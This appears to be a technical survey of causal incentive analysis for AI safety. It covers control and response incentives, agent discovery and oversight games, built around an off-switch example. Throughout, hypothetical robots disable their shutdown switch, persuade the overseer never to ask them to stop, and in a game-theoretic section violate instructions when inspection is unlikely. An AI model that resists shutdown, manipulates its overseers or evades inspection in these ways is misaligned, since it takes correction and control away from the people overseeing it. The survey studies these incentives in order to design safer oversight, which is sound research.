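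Some researchers have proposed adding an impact measure to an agent's objective, which penalizes the agent for moving a sensitive variable away from its baseline value. Carey notes that this creates a control incentive on that variable, because the variable now affects the reward. A recommender penalized for changes in its users' politics would have a reason to suppress other people's extremist content as well as to avoid promoting it. Some designers might want this, but if the sensitive variable were the overseer's opinion of the robot, the penalty could give the robot a reason to stop anyone else from changing that opinion.

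Testing for impact incentives also catches a case that testing for control incentives can miss. Carey credits Paul Christiano with the example of a Q-learner, a system that learns to estimate the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the next state of the world is on a path from its action to its reward, so the graph admits a control incentive. If we model only the part that picks the action and treat the estimate as its utility, the next state becomes a side effect and the control incentive disappears. The physical system hasn't changed, and its influence on the world may be just as finely tuned to its objective. The test for impact incentives flags the next state under either model. So even when the control incentive test rules an incentive out, that result depends on having modelled the right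 agent.

### More than one decision

When an agent acts several times, whether it has an incentive at one decision can depend on its other decisions. Carey gives the example of a combination lock with two wheels that must both be set to 9. If the agent sets the first wheel correctly, it has a control incentive on the second, but if it sets the first to 8, it has none because the lock will stay shut regardless. The incentive on the second wheel therefore depends on assuming that the agent sets the first one optimally.

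To rule out an incentive at one decision in either sense, we can turn all the other decisions into chance nodes and apply the single-decision test. If the test finds no path, the agent has no incentive at that decision, whatever policy it follows elsewhere. This produces more false alarms, because the test allows for every way the agent might behave at the other decisions, including ways that no competent agent would.

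### Yes-or-no answers and false alarms

A critic could object that, in a detailed diagram, these tests flag almost everything between the agent and its reward, and that they give the same result for a huge incentive and a negligible one. Carey accepts that nobody knows how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one. He suggests that researchers might settle this with an argument like the one showing that variables with an open path between them are dependent in almost all models.

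Even if that worked, most of the incentives it confirmed could be tiny. If the overseer pressed the switch only once in 10,000 days and disabling it reduced the robot's reward by 1, the robot would leave it alone and earn 9.999 a day on average. It would earn 10 if it could disable the switch without that penalty, so it has a control incentive on shutdown worth 0.001 a day.

Knowing the size of an incentive would help predict what the agent does, but it wouldn't always be enough. We have to compare what the agent gains through the variable with what it loses in other ways by its choice. In the switch example, the robot gains 2 by controlling shutdown, whether the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 or 3. It disables the switch when the penalty is 1 but not when it is 3.

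Everitt and colleagues reply that relying on structure alone is "both a strength and a weakness". It lets designers draw firm conclusions before they know how strongly one variable affects another, but they still have to know which variables affect which. Designers often know this because many of the arrows follow from their own choices about the agent and its objective. For example, a designer knows whether the reward depends on a file that the agent can edit. Carey adds that designers with plenty of experimental data may be able to measure the property they care about directly, without a graphical test.

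This is a good defence of the tests as a way to compare designs. If one design has no path from the agent's decision through the overseer's beliefs to its reward and another does, the first is safer in that respect whatever the numbers are. But the tests are weak at predicting what a particular agent will do. Measuring the incentives would help, though where people's opinions are involved it would require either further assumptions or a definition of an incentive that an experiment could test, because U_{X_d} is a counterfactual. Carey proposes that future work start from a particular safety problem, such as keeping a system under human control, and use incentive concepts only where that problem calls for them.

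## Testing whether the agent's decisions track human instructions

The tests for control concern the agent's influence on its surroundings. An overseer also needs instructions to influence what the agent does. Whether they do depends on what the agent can observe and on whether the observation helps it get more reward.

### Which observations help the agent

An observation is material if removing it would lower the agent's best expected utility. To check this in a SCIM, we compute that utility with and without the information link from the observation, and the difference is the value of information. For a variable that the agent doesn't observe, we add a link instead of deleting one. The variable can't be downstream of the decision, because the added link would create a cycle. For example, the robot can't observe whether it has shut down before deciding whether to prevent the shutdown. In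 the switch example, seeing the overseer's instruction before choosing raises the robot's best expected reward from 9 to 9.8, so the instruction has a value of information of 0.8.

A graphical test can often show that an observation is useless. Everitt and colleagues call an observation X of the decision D nonrequisite if

X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

Here U^D stands for the utility nodes downstream of D, Pa^D for the agent's observations, and ⊥ for d-separation. Given the agent's decision and its other observations, X provides no further evidence about any reward the agent can affect. The agent can therefore ignore X without loss, so the test is sound.

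Completeness is harder to prove, because an observation can be evidence about the reward and still be useless. Suppose the robot learns each morning whether that day carries a bonus of 5, which it gets whatever it does. This information changes its expected reward but never its best choice. Nielsen and Jensen's attempted proof in 1999 overlooked this possibility. Everitt and colleagues proved completeness by showing how to build, for any graph in which X is not d-separated from the reward, a model in which X changes the best choice. In the simplest case, X shows a coin flip and the agent earns 1 for matching it. If the open path runs through a collider, they use a code in which X and a hidden bit Q are independent coin flips and the agent also observes whether the two agree. Neither observation alone is evidence about Q, but together they reveal it. An agent that earns 1 for naming Q succeeds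 every time if it sees X, and half the time if it doesn't.

Deleting every useless link from a diagram with one decision gives its minimal reduction, which the test for value of control also uses. The best policy is easier to find in the reduced diagram because there are fewer policies to compare.

### The response incentive

Materiality covers only variables the agent observes directly, but designers often care about variables further upstream, such as the overseer's reasons for giving an instruction. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced the response incentive to cover both. A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention do(X = x) would change the agent's decision in at least one setting of the exogenous factors. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

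The definition uses interventions because correlations can be misleading. Suppose a motor fault makes the overseer press the switch, and the robot can see the fault but not the press. If the robot stops whenever it sees the fault, it may stop on exactly the days when the overseer wants it to. But it would carry on if the overseer pressed the switch on a day without a fault.

An agent has a response incentive for a variable only if it can respond to that variable and has a reason to. Carey and Langlois's paper gives the example of a lecturer who cares about students' test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Knowing which students will fall ill would help, but the lecturer can't know this in advance. The lecturer does know what the reviewers thought of a recent paper, but that is irrelevant to the tests. The number of graduate students in the class is both known and relevant,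 so the lecturer can have a response incentive for it.

A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. The path is necessary because some optimal policy uses only the links in the minimal reduction. If no path there leads from X to the decision, that policy makes the same choice whatever value X takes.

Everitt and colleagues apply the three-step test to a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model observes each applicant's gender and high school, and is rewarded for accurate predictions. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these.

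1. Check the link from gender. Given the school and the prediction, no open path connects gender to accuracy, so delete the link.
2. Check the link from the school. A path runs from the school through education and the grade to accuracy, so keep the link.
3. Look for directed paths to the prediction in what remains. One starts at race and passes through the school, but none starts at gender.

The graph therefore admits a response incentive on race, even though the model never observes race. Race has no value of information, because it adds nothing once the model observes the school. If the university hides the school, nothing the model observes depends on race, so there is no response incentive. But observing an applicant's race could then improve the model's performance.

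A prediction is counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, would change the prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense exactly when the attribute has a response incentive, so designers can use the test for response incentives to decide which inputs to withhold.

The designer of an off switch wants the agent to have a response incentive. The test is less helpful for this purpose because it can't prove that the agent has any reason to follow an instruction, though it can prove that some optimal policy ignores one.

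### Responding without obeying

If the robot in the switch example sees the instruction before it chooses, its only optimal policy is to disable the switch exactly when the overseer is about to press it. The instruction has a response incentive, because changing it changes what the robot does, but the robot responds by preventing the shutdown. An obedient robot shuts down whenever the overseer asks, so it must respond to the instruction if it does any work. But a response incentive doesn't guarantee obedience, because it shows only that the decision depends on the instruction. We have to look at the optimal policy to find out how.

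### Penalising the robot for carrying on

Designers could try to give the robot an incentive to obey. Suppose it has no switch to disable. It sees the instruction H and chooses to stop, which earns 0, or continue, which earns 10. If it continues after the overseer has asked it to stop, it incurs a penalty k. The overseer still asks it to stop with probability 0.2.

| Penalty k | Graph test for a response incentive on H | Robot's choice when the overseer says stop | Expected reward | Value of information of H |
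|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rules it out | continue | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | admits it | continue | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | admits it | stop | 8 | 2 |

With no penalty, the graph is H → D → U, so the instruction can affect the reward only through the robot's choice. The link from H to D is therefore useless, and the robot can ignore the overseer. Any penalty k adds an arrow from H to U, and the graph then admits a response incentive. But if k is less than 10, continuing against the instruction still earns more than stopping, so the robot always continues and the model has no response incentive. If k is exactly 10, both choices earn the same, so some optimal policies still ignore the instruction. If k is above 10, every optimal policy stops when the overseer says to.

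The graph is the same for a penalty of 5 as for a penalty of 20, so designers can't tell from it whether the robot will obey. They need to know how much the robot would gain by continuing to work. If a particular day's work is worth 30 instead of 10, a penalty of 20 is too small and the robot keeps working despite the instruction.

### Persuading the overseer

In the next case, the penalty is still 20, but the robot can persuade the overseer never to ask it to stop before it sees the instruction. Doing so reduces its reward by 1. If the robot doesn't persuade the overseer, it stops on a fifth of days and earns 8 on average. If it does, it works every day and earns 10 − 1 = 9, so the best policy is to persuade.

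The robot has an instrumental control incentive on the instruction. If it gave up the reward needed to persuade the overseer but the instructions stayed as before, it would earn 7 instead of 9. The penalty the designers added to make the robot follow instructions also gives it this incentive to influence them. With no penalty, the instruction makes no difference to the robot's reward, so persuasion gains it nothing. As the penalty k rises to 10, the gain from persuasion rises to 2, before subtracting the reward given up to persuade, because the robot avoids a larger expected penalty. Above 10 the gain stays at 2, because the robot would stop rather than take the penalty.

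Persuasion also weakens the robot's reason to obey. Once the robot has persuaded the overseer, a shutdown instruction has probability zero, so a policy that would ignore one does as well as one that would obey. Some optimal policies would stop if instructed and others would carry on, so the instruction no longer has a response incentive. An observer would see no disobedience under either kind of policy, because no shutdown instruction arrives. The proposed remedies mostly change the robot's objective so that it does equally well whichever instruction it receives.

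### Several decisions: soluble diagrams

The persuasion example has two decisions, and the test described so far is complete only for one. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extended it to many diagrams with several. A diagram is soluble if we can order its decisions so that the best rule for each one doesn't depend on the rules the agent followed earlier. To check this, we give each decision D_i an extra parent Π_i, which stands for the rule behind it. The diagram is soluble if, for some order and every i,

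Π_{<i} ⊥ U(D_i) | D_i, Pa(D_i)

where Π_{<i} stands for the rules behind the earlier decisions and U(D_i) for the utility nodes downstream of D_i.

A diagram is always soluble if the agent remembers all its past decisions and observations. It stays soluble if the agent forgets only things that no longer matter. If we give the utility lost through persuasion its own node, the robot in the last example can forget whether it persuaded the overseer, because the instruction it receives is enough to determine what it should do next. The diagram for the two-day robot that couldn't remember whether it had already disabled its switch is insoluble, because the robot's best rule for the second day depends on its rule for the first.

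In a soluble diagram, we delete useless links one at a time until none remain. The order doesn't affect the result, but one pass may not be enough, because deleting one link can make another useless. Suppose a robot sees an instruction in the morning and decides what note to leave itself. In the evening it sees both the note and the instruction before deciding whether to stop. The note adds no information to the instruction, so we delete the link from the note to the evening decision. The morning decision then can't affect any reward, so the link from the instruction to that decision becomes useless too.

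Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved that it never deletes a link that could be useful. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that every link it leaves from a chance node is useful in at least one model with that graph. This is harder to prove when there is a second decision, because the second can achieve what the first would have. For example, if the agent earns a point when its last decision matches a coin flip, and it can see the coin both times, seeing it at the first decision doesn't help.

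Their solution is to make the later decision reveal what the earlier one did. Two hidden coins are numbered 0 and 1, and the visible flip also comes up 0 or 1. In the first decision, the agent picks which hidden coin to see. In the later decision, it names one of the hidden coins and says how that coin landed. It earns one point if it is right about how the coin landed and another if the coin's number matches the visible flip. An agent that sees the flip before its first decision picks the matching coin and earns 2. Otherwise it picks the other coin half the time and then has to guess how the matching one landed, so it earns 1.75 on average.

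The paper applies the test to a model in which a human suggests an action at each step and an AI system chooses what to do. The human's orders can have value of information, which supports an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from them. This is a limited reason to follow orders, because if the system could observe everything the orders depend on, the test would delete the link from the orders to its decision.

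Van Merwijk and colleagues added the test to PyCID, so the library can check value of information in diagrams with several decisions, contrary to its project page. They left response incentives in such diagrams to future work. We can still turn the other decisions into chance nodes, as for control incentives, and rule out a response incentive if the single-decision test finds no path.

### Insoluble diagrams

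The theorem doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own decisions. An agent that follows a fixed plan doesn't need to look up what it did, even if the graph leaves that link in place. But *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example where this memory is essential. An agent sees a coin flip before its first decision, but at its second it knows only what it decided the first time. It earns 1 if its second decision matches the flip. It can always succeed by using its first decision as a message to itself, choosing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Without access to that decision, it succeeds half the time. The diagram is insoluble because the meaning of the message depends on the rule that produced it. An overseer's instruction could reach a later decision in the same way.

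Lee and Bareinboim published the strongest known test for insoluble diagrams in 2020. It can show that some observations, and some memories of past decisions, are useless, but nobody has proved that it finds all those that the graph alone could rule out. Carey and colleagues proved part of this for graphs in which every decision can affect the reward and every observation passes the usual d-separation test. In these graphs, if the first of Lee and Bareinboim's conditions also fails for all the observations, then any of them can be material.

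Their method doesn't work for the remaining conditions. To prove that a decision needs an observation, one has to build a model in which the agent can't get the same information elsewhere. But in some graphs, the agent can encode the observation in the difference between two other decisions, so a later decision can depend on that difference and doesn't need a direct link to the observation.

Despite this gap, an analyst can safely delete the links that the test identifies as useless. But the test may miss a link that is useless in every model, and the analyst might then believe that an agent could have a reason to heed an instruction when it couldn't.

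The general problem still appears to be open. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a sufficient condition for dropping an observation when there are many decisions, but not a complete test. Knowing every probability and payoff doesn't make the problem easy either. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) studies decision problems where these are all given but the agent may forget what it once knew. Deciding whether perfect memory would be worth at least a given amount is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every such problem.

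## Finding out which parts of a system are agents

The tests for control and response all start from a diagram in which the analyst has marked one node as the agent's decision. If the analyst marks the wrong node, the results can be wrong too. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, replace this judgement with an experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

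This definition distinguishes between two robots in the switch example that both disable the switch every day. One learns from its rewards and has found that disabling the switch earns the most. The other follows a fixed rule, "always disable". We can tell them apart only by changing their circumstances.

### Mechanism variables

A mechanised causal graph adds nodes to an ordinary causal graph for the rules that connect its variables. Each original variable, called an object-level variable, gets a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its parents. In the switch example, M_H is the probability that the overseer presses the switch, M_S is the rule for whether the robot keeps running, M_U is the rule for its reward, and M_D is its policy.

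The arrows between object-level variables are the same as before. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable, and an arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first would change the second. Arrows between mechanisms can form a cycle, for example when two players each adjust to the other's strategy.

Causal researchers usually assume that mechanisms are independent. For example, moving people to higher ground doesn't change the physical law that makes high places cold. Agents are the exception, because their policies depend on how the rest of the world works. An arrow into a mechanism is therefore evidence that an agent may be present.

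Intervening on a variable, such as by pressing the switch on a single day, leaves the robot's policy as it was. But the robot can learn a new policy if we intervene on a mechanism, such as by changing how often the overseer presses the switch and keeping it that way for months. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine a task that repeats many times, and measure the policy once learning has settled down.

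### Experiments on the switch

Suppose we make three separate changes to the mechanisms, and let the robots learn after each one.

| Change | Expected reward for leaving the switch | Expected reward for disabling it | Robot that adapts | Robot with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 9 | disables | disables |
| running earns nothing | 0 | −1 | leaves it | disables |
| the robot's attempt to disable the switch no longer works | 8 | 7 | leaves it | disables |
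| the overseer presses on 5% of days | 9.5 | 9 | leaves it | disables |

The robot that adapts changes its policy every time, so its M_D has arrows from M_U, M_S and M_H. The robot with the fixed rule never changes its policy, so its M_D has no incoming arrows.

Kenton and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general procedure.

1. To find the arrows, take each pair of nodes in turn. Fix all the other nodes by intervention, give the first node different values, and draw an arrow if the second one changes.
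2. To find out what an agent values for its own sake, test each arrow from one mechanism, M_W, to another, M_V. Make W's children ignore their parents, and check that M_V still responds to M_W. Then make V's children ignore their parents instead, and check that the response disappears. An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal.
3. Label V a decision and W a utility if there is a terminal arrow from M_W to M_V. All other nodes are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows link together belong to the same agent.

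The arrow from M_U to M_D is terminal. U has no children, so the first check changes nothing and the robot still responds to its reward. If S and U did not depend on D, the robot's choice would not affect its reward, and it would have no reason to respond. The arrow from M_S fails the first check, because once U is constant the robot has no reason to care whether it is running. The arrow from M_H also fails, because once S is constant, disabling the switch only lowers the robot's reward by 1, however often the overseer presses it. The procedure therefore labels D a decision, U a utility, and H and S chance nodes, which matches the original diagram. For the robot with the fixed rule, it finds no decisions or utilities, and so no agent.

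### What the procedure guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram, including which decisions and utilities belong to which agent, under five assumptions.

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
- Agents find out about every change to the mechanisms and respond optimally.
- An agent with several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
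- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

The first assumption excludes some realistic cases. Suppose a robot's action affects only its overseer's reward, and the overseer's response affects only the robot's reward. The procedure then labels the robot's action a chance node, even though the robot might gain by adopting a policy that the overseer would reward.

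With weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds every decision whose effects matter enough to the agent, provided the diagram includes those effects and the experimenter can change them in ways the agent can respond to. However, it may also label some other nodes as decisions.

A companion algorithm works in the opposite direction, from a diagram to the arrows between mechanisms. To find out whether M_X affects M_D, it gives X an extra parent and checks whether this parent is d-separated from the agent's later utilities, given the decision and what the agent observes. In the switch example, a new parent of H has an open path through H and S to U, so the algorithm draws an arrow from M_H to M_D. If the robot sees the instruction before choosing, observing H blocks the path, so the algorithm draws no arrow. This is correct because the robot then disables the switch exactly when the overseer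 is about to press it, so its policy doesn't depend on how often that happens.

### Diagrams that turned out to be wrong

Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommender system that earns reward for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In their diagram, no path runs from the recommended posts through the user's later opinions to the reward, so by their test, the recommender has no control incentive on those opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that this result depends on where the predictions come from. If developers fit the model to past users' clicks, it reflects how posts changed those users' opinions. Had those users reacted differently, both the predictions and the recommender's policy would have been different. In the mechanised graph, a path runs from the mechanism for the user's later opinions, through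 the mechanism for the reward, to the policy. The recommender may therefore be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

Predictions built in another way might not have this problem, but the original diagram looks the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust the graphical tests for incentives only when no arrow points to the mechanism of a non-decision node. This condition limits where the earlier results apply. For example, a robot whose reward comes from a model fitted to its overseer's ratings would fail it if changing how the overseer reacts to the robot would also change the model.

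Actor-critic systems, which are common in reinforcement learning, raise the same puzzle as Christiano's Q-learner and led to another mistake. A critic learns to estimate the reward for each action accurately, while an actor learns to pick the action with the highest estimate. In the switch example, an accurate critic would estimate 8 for leaving the switch and 9 for disabling it, so the actor would disable it. But if a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the robot's state and reward are not on any path from the critic's estimates to its accuracy score. The test then wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to control whether it is running.

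The discovery procedure identifies two agents, a critic that responds to how the state and reward work and an actor that responds to the critic, so the single-agent tests don't apply to this diagram. A coarser diagram without the critic has one agent, which chooses actions to get reward, and there the test finds a control incentive on the robot's state.

The procedure also clarifies what an agent knows about being overridden. In the mechanised graph, the agent's policy adapts to how overrides generally work, but the agent doesn't see individual overrides. Langlois and Everitt, who had studied agents whose actions a human can replace, drew the policy as an ordinary decision with an information link from the replacement, which makes it look as though the agent sees each override before it acts.

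### The cost of the experiments

The switch example has eight nodes once we include the mechanisms. Even if each node had only two settings, there would be 128 ways to fix the other seven while watching one, so finding the arrows by trying every combination would take 1,024 experiments. More efficient methods exist, but any method has to let the system adapt when we measure its policy, and an exact measurement would take infinitely many rounds. Kenton and colleagues treated their examples as thought experiments, which takes much less work but relies on the modeller to predict correctly how the system would adapt.

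Many trained systems can't adapt once their developers have frozen them. By this definition, a frozen policy is usually not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. Kenton and colleagues compare a frozen policy to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adjust. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. In the same way, the rule "always disable" could be the product of an agent if an engineer chose it because of what the robot earns.

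This is inconvenient for anyone who wants to test a deployed system, but it suits incentive analysis, which aims to predict what training would produce. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency in AI systems on Kenton and colleagues' definition.

### The answer depends on the variables

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if we leave out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Similarly, if we leave the reward out of the switch example, the procedure labels the robot's state as the utility. The robot then seems to value running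 for its own sake, though it actually runs to get the reward.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise the related objection that *Discovering Agents* doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism, and that the same causal model can contain an agent when drawn with mechanism variables but no agent when drawn without them. They also object that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer and is hard to apply in practice, and they propose a numerical score instead.

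Others doubt that the question has an objective answer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that deciding whether a system is an agent always requires arbitrary choices, such as where to draw the boundary between it and its environment. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse in a maze wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

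These arguments are persuasive about whether something is an agent, but they weaken the experiments less. Once we have chosen the variables and how to intervene on them, it is a matter of fact whether the robot stops disabling its switch when running earns it nothing. And a designer worried about the off switch has a good reason to include it among the variables.

### What behaviour alone can show

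An observer can often watch a system but can't change its surroundings and retrain it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes how a policy, a goal and a world model are related. Planning finds a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a world model. The paper adds the remaining case by showing how to extract a world model from a sufficiently general agent's policy and goal. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, but someone watching an unfamiliar system may have only its policy.

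Even knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI system that has learned exactly how two treatments work in its training environment. Treatment 1 leads to a good outcome 60% of the time, and treatment 0 does so 40% of the time. The system is then used for patients who all take a second drug that artificially improves their blood pressure. In one causal model that fits all the training data, treatment 1 works for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In another that fits equally well, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Nobody can tell from the system's behaviour in training which of these models it has learned, and so which treatment it will choose.

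Their main theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a choice. For an agent that observes nothing, with utility Y scaled to lie between 0 and 1, we can be sure that it won't choose d\* after an intervention that sets Z to z if and only if some other choice d satisfies

E_d[Y · 1(Z = z)] + E_{d\*}[(1 − Y) · 1(Z = z)] > 1

where 1(Z = z) is 1 when Z has the value z in the training environment and 0 otherwise. The left side can't be more than the probability of z under d plus its probability under d\*. In the switch example, the overseer presses on a fifth of days whatever the robot does, so the left side is at most 0.4. We therefore can't use the robot's behaviour to rule out either choice for a world in which someone forces a press every day.

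A diagram can help us predict what the robot will do. If we know that the robot's own model contains no common cause of the press and the reward, we can treat a forced press as having the same effect as an ordinary one. The robot would get a reward of 0 for leaving the switch alone and 9 for disabling it, so we can predict that it will disable the switch.

Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour alone can't reveal whether a system believes its decisions are fair or harmful. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) likewise warns that behaviour can be misleading, and argues for looking at the mechanisms that produce it. There is still no general theory, and according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), mathematicians have yet to define goals and beliefs precisely enough to measure them in an AI system.

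### When a group counts as one agent

The coarser diagram of the actor-critic system gave a sensible answer, but Kenton and colleagues didn't prove that it was a legitimate simplification. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that it was, using causal abstraction. A simple model is a valid abstraction of a detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model. A group counts as a collective agent if a valid abstraction represents it as one decision-maker that responds rationally to some utility function. The group's behaviour must also change in at least some circumstances, because any behaviour maximises a constant utility function.

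The one-step actor-critic system meets these conditions. The critic's most accurate estimate for each action is that action's expected reward, so the actor picks the action with the highest expected reward no matter how the environment or the reward changes. The proof assumes that the critic is as accurate as possible, but real critics are less accurate than that.

A shared goal isn't enough to make a group one agent. Suppose two robots both earn 2 if they both disable a switch, 1 if they both leave it alone, and 0 if they do different things. If both leave it alone, neither gains by changing only its own choice, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both robots would always disable the switch. Treating the pair as one agent could therefore give the wrong prediction, unless each robot assumes the other will adapt to its choice. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* makes this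 mistake when a human and a robot share a utility, because it assigns all their decisions to one agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the result by modelling each country as one agent. Compared with a baseline that assumed nothing had changed, the model reduced the error by 88.6% when each country took the median vote, and by 95.0% under a scheme that pays citizens to report their preferences honestly. The second result is less informative, because under that scheme a country's total utility has exactly the form that the model assumes. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. Much of that error probably comes from the random draw, which no model based on preferences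 could predict.

These methods could matter for safety schemes that rely on AI systems opposing each other, such as debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge. If the debaters act as one agent with its own goal, the judge loses the benefit of their disagreement. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a collective agent if none of its members' policies respond to other mechanisms, as long as the abstraction covers every possible setting of the simple model and keeps all the information the group acts on. Two robots that always disable their switches therefore can't form a collective agent. But the theorem doesn't cover groups with even one member that adapts, which is the usual case if training counts as adapting. It also describes agents in equilibrium, which agents that learn alongside each other may never reach.

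## Modelling the overseer as a second decision-maker

The diagrams so far have mostly treated the overseer as part of the agent's surroundings. In the switch example, the overseer presses the switch 20% of the time, however much the robot gains or loses by disabling it. A chance node can represent this overseer, or one who reacts to the robot by a fixed rule, such as pressing the switch whenever a warning lamp comes on. An overseer who would change the rule in response to a change in the agent's incentives needs a decision node and a utility node. For example, an auditor who hears that the fines for cheating have gone up may check less often, so the agent's best policy depends on the auditor's response as well as on the fine.

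### Games drawn as graphs

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) in the early 2000s. In a MAID, each decision node and each utility node belongs to one player. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) turned MAIDs into causal games by requiring the arrows to represent causal relationships whatever policies the players choose. A structural causal game is the multi-player counterpart of a SCIM.

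We can predict a single agent's behaviour by finding an optimal policy. When there are several agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could increase its expected utility by changing only its own policy.

### An oversight game

Suppose an agent decides whether to follow an instruction, and an overseer decides whether to inspect its work. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing. If the agent ignores the instruction, it gains 2 when the overseer doesn't inspect and loses 8 when the overseer does. The overseer loses 1 by inspecting and 4 if a violation goes unnoticed.

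| | Overseer inspects | Overseer doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | agent −8, overseer −1 | agent 2, overseer −4 |
| Agent complies | agent 0, overseer −1 | agent 0, overseer 0 |

The MAID has one decision and one utility node for each player, with arrows from both decisions to both utilities.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the overseer always inspects, the agent complies, and the overseer would then do better not to inspect. If the overseer never inspects, the agent violates, and inspecting becomes worthwhile. In equilibrium both players must randomise, and a player will do so only if both options have the same expected payoff. Let p be the probability of an inspection and q the probability of a violation.

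- Violating earns the agent 2(1 − p) − 8p = 2 − 10p, and complying earns 0. These are equal when p = 0.2.
- Inspecting earns the overseer −1, and not inspecting earns −4q. These are equal when q = 0.25.

The overseer therefore inspects 20% of the time and the agent violates 25% of the time. Each player's payoffs determine the other's rate, so designers who want fewer violations would do better to reduce the payoff the overseer loses by inspecting. If that loss were 0.4, the violation rate would fall to 10%.

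### Which decisions have to be solved together

A relevance graph shows how the players' policies depend on each other. It has a node for each decision rule, and an arrow from one rule to another if the best choice of the second can depend on the first. Koller and Milch's test for these arrows uses d-separation, as does the algorithm that draws arrows between mechanism variables. In the oversight game, we give the inspection an extra parent and find an open path from that parent, through the inspection, to the agent's utility. The agent's best policy therefore depends on the overseer's. The overseer's best policy also depends on the agent's, so the relevance graph has a cycle and we have to solve for both policies at once.

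When there is no cycle, we can solve one decision at a time. A subgame is a part of the game that we can solve without knowing the policies elsewhere. Hammond and colleagues show that a MAID often has more subgames than the game tree for the same problem, because the graph shows when a past event that a player can't observe makes no difference to their choice.

### Changing the penalty before or after the players choose

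Suppose the designers increase the agent's loss from 8 to 18. The effect depends on whether the players find out before they choose their policies. Hammond and colleagues call the change a pre-policy intervention if the players know about it in advance, and a post-policy intervention if it comes after they have chosen.

If both players know about the new penalty, violating earns the agent 2 − 20p, so the inspection rate in equilibrium falls to 10%. The overseer's payoffs haven't changed, so the agent still violates 25% of the time. Unnoticed violations rise from 20% of tasks to 22.5%. The overseer saves on inspections but loses as much from the extra unnoticed violations, so its average loss is still 1 per task.

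If the penalty goes up after the players have settled on their policies, the overseer still inspects 20% of the time and the agent still violates 25% of the time, but the agent's average payoff per task falls from 0 to −0.5.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to cases in between, where each player responds only to the interventions they can see. If the agent knows about the new penalty but the overseer doesn't, the overseer continues to inspect 20% of the time. Violating would then leave the agent 2 worse off on average, so it always complies.

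| Who knows about the higher penalty when choosing | Inspections | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 20% | 25% |
| both players | 10% | 25% |
| only the agent | 20% | 0% |

A model that draws the overseer as a chance node with a 20% inspection rate gives the last row. That is correct if something outside the game, such as a regulation, fixes the rate. Otherwise, the model makes the higher penalty appear to solve the problem completely, when the penalty doesn't reduce it at all.

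The same thing can happen outside AI. Hammond and colleagues model a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers charging renewing customers more than new ones. The regulator expected customers to benefit on average. The model uses market data from 2013 to 2018 and has two insurers, who know about the ban when they set their prices. The average customer ends up about £29 worse off, because the insurers find it more profitable to charge everyone a high price than to compete for customers who switch. If the regulator also removed the cost of switching, the average customer would be £20 better off than before the ban.

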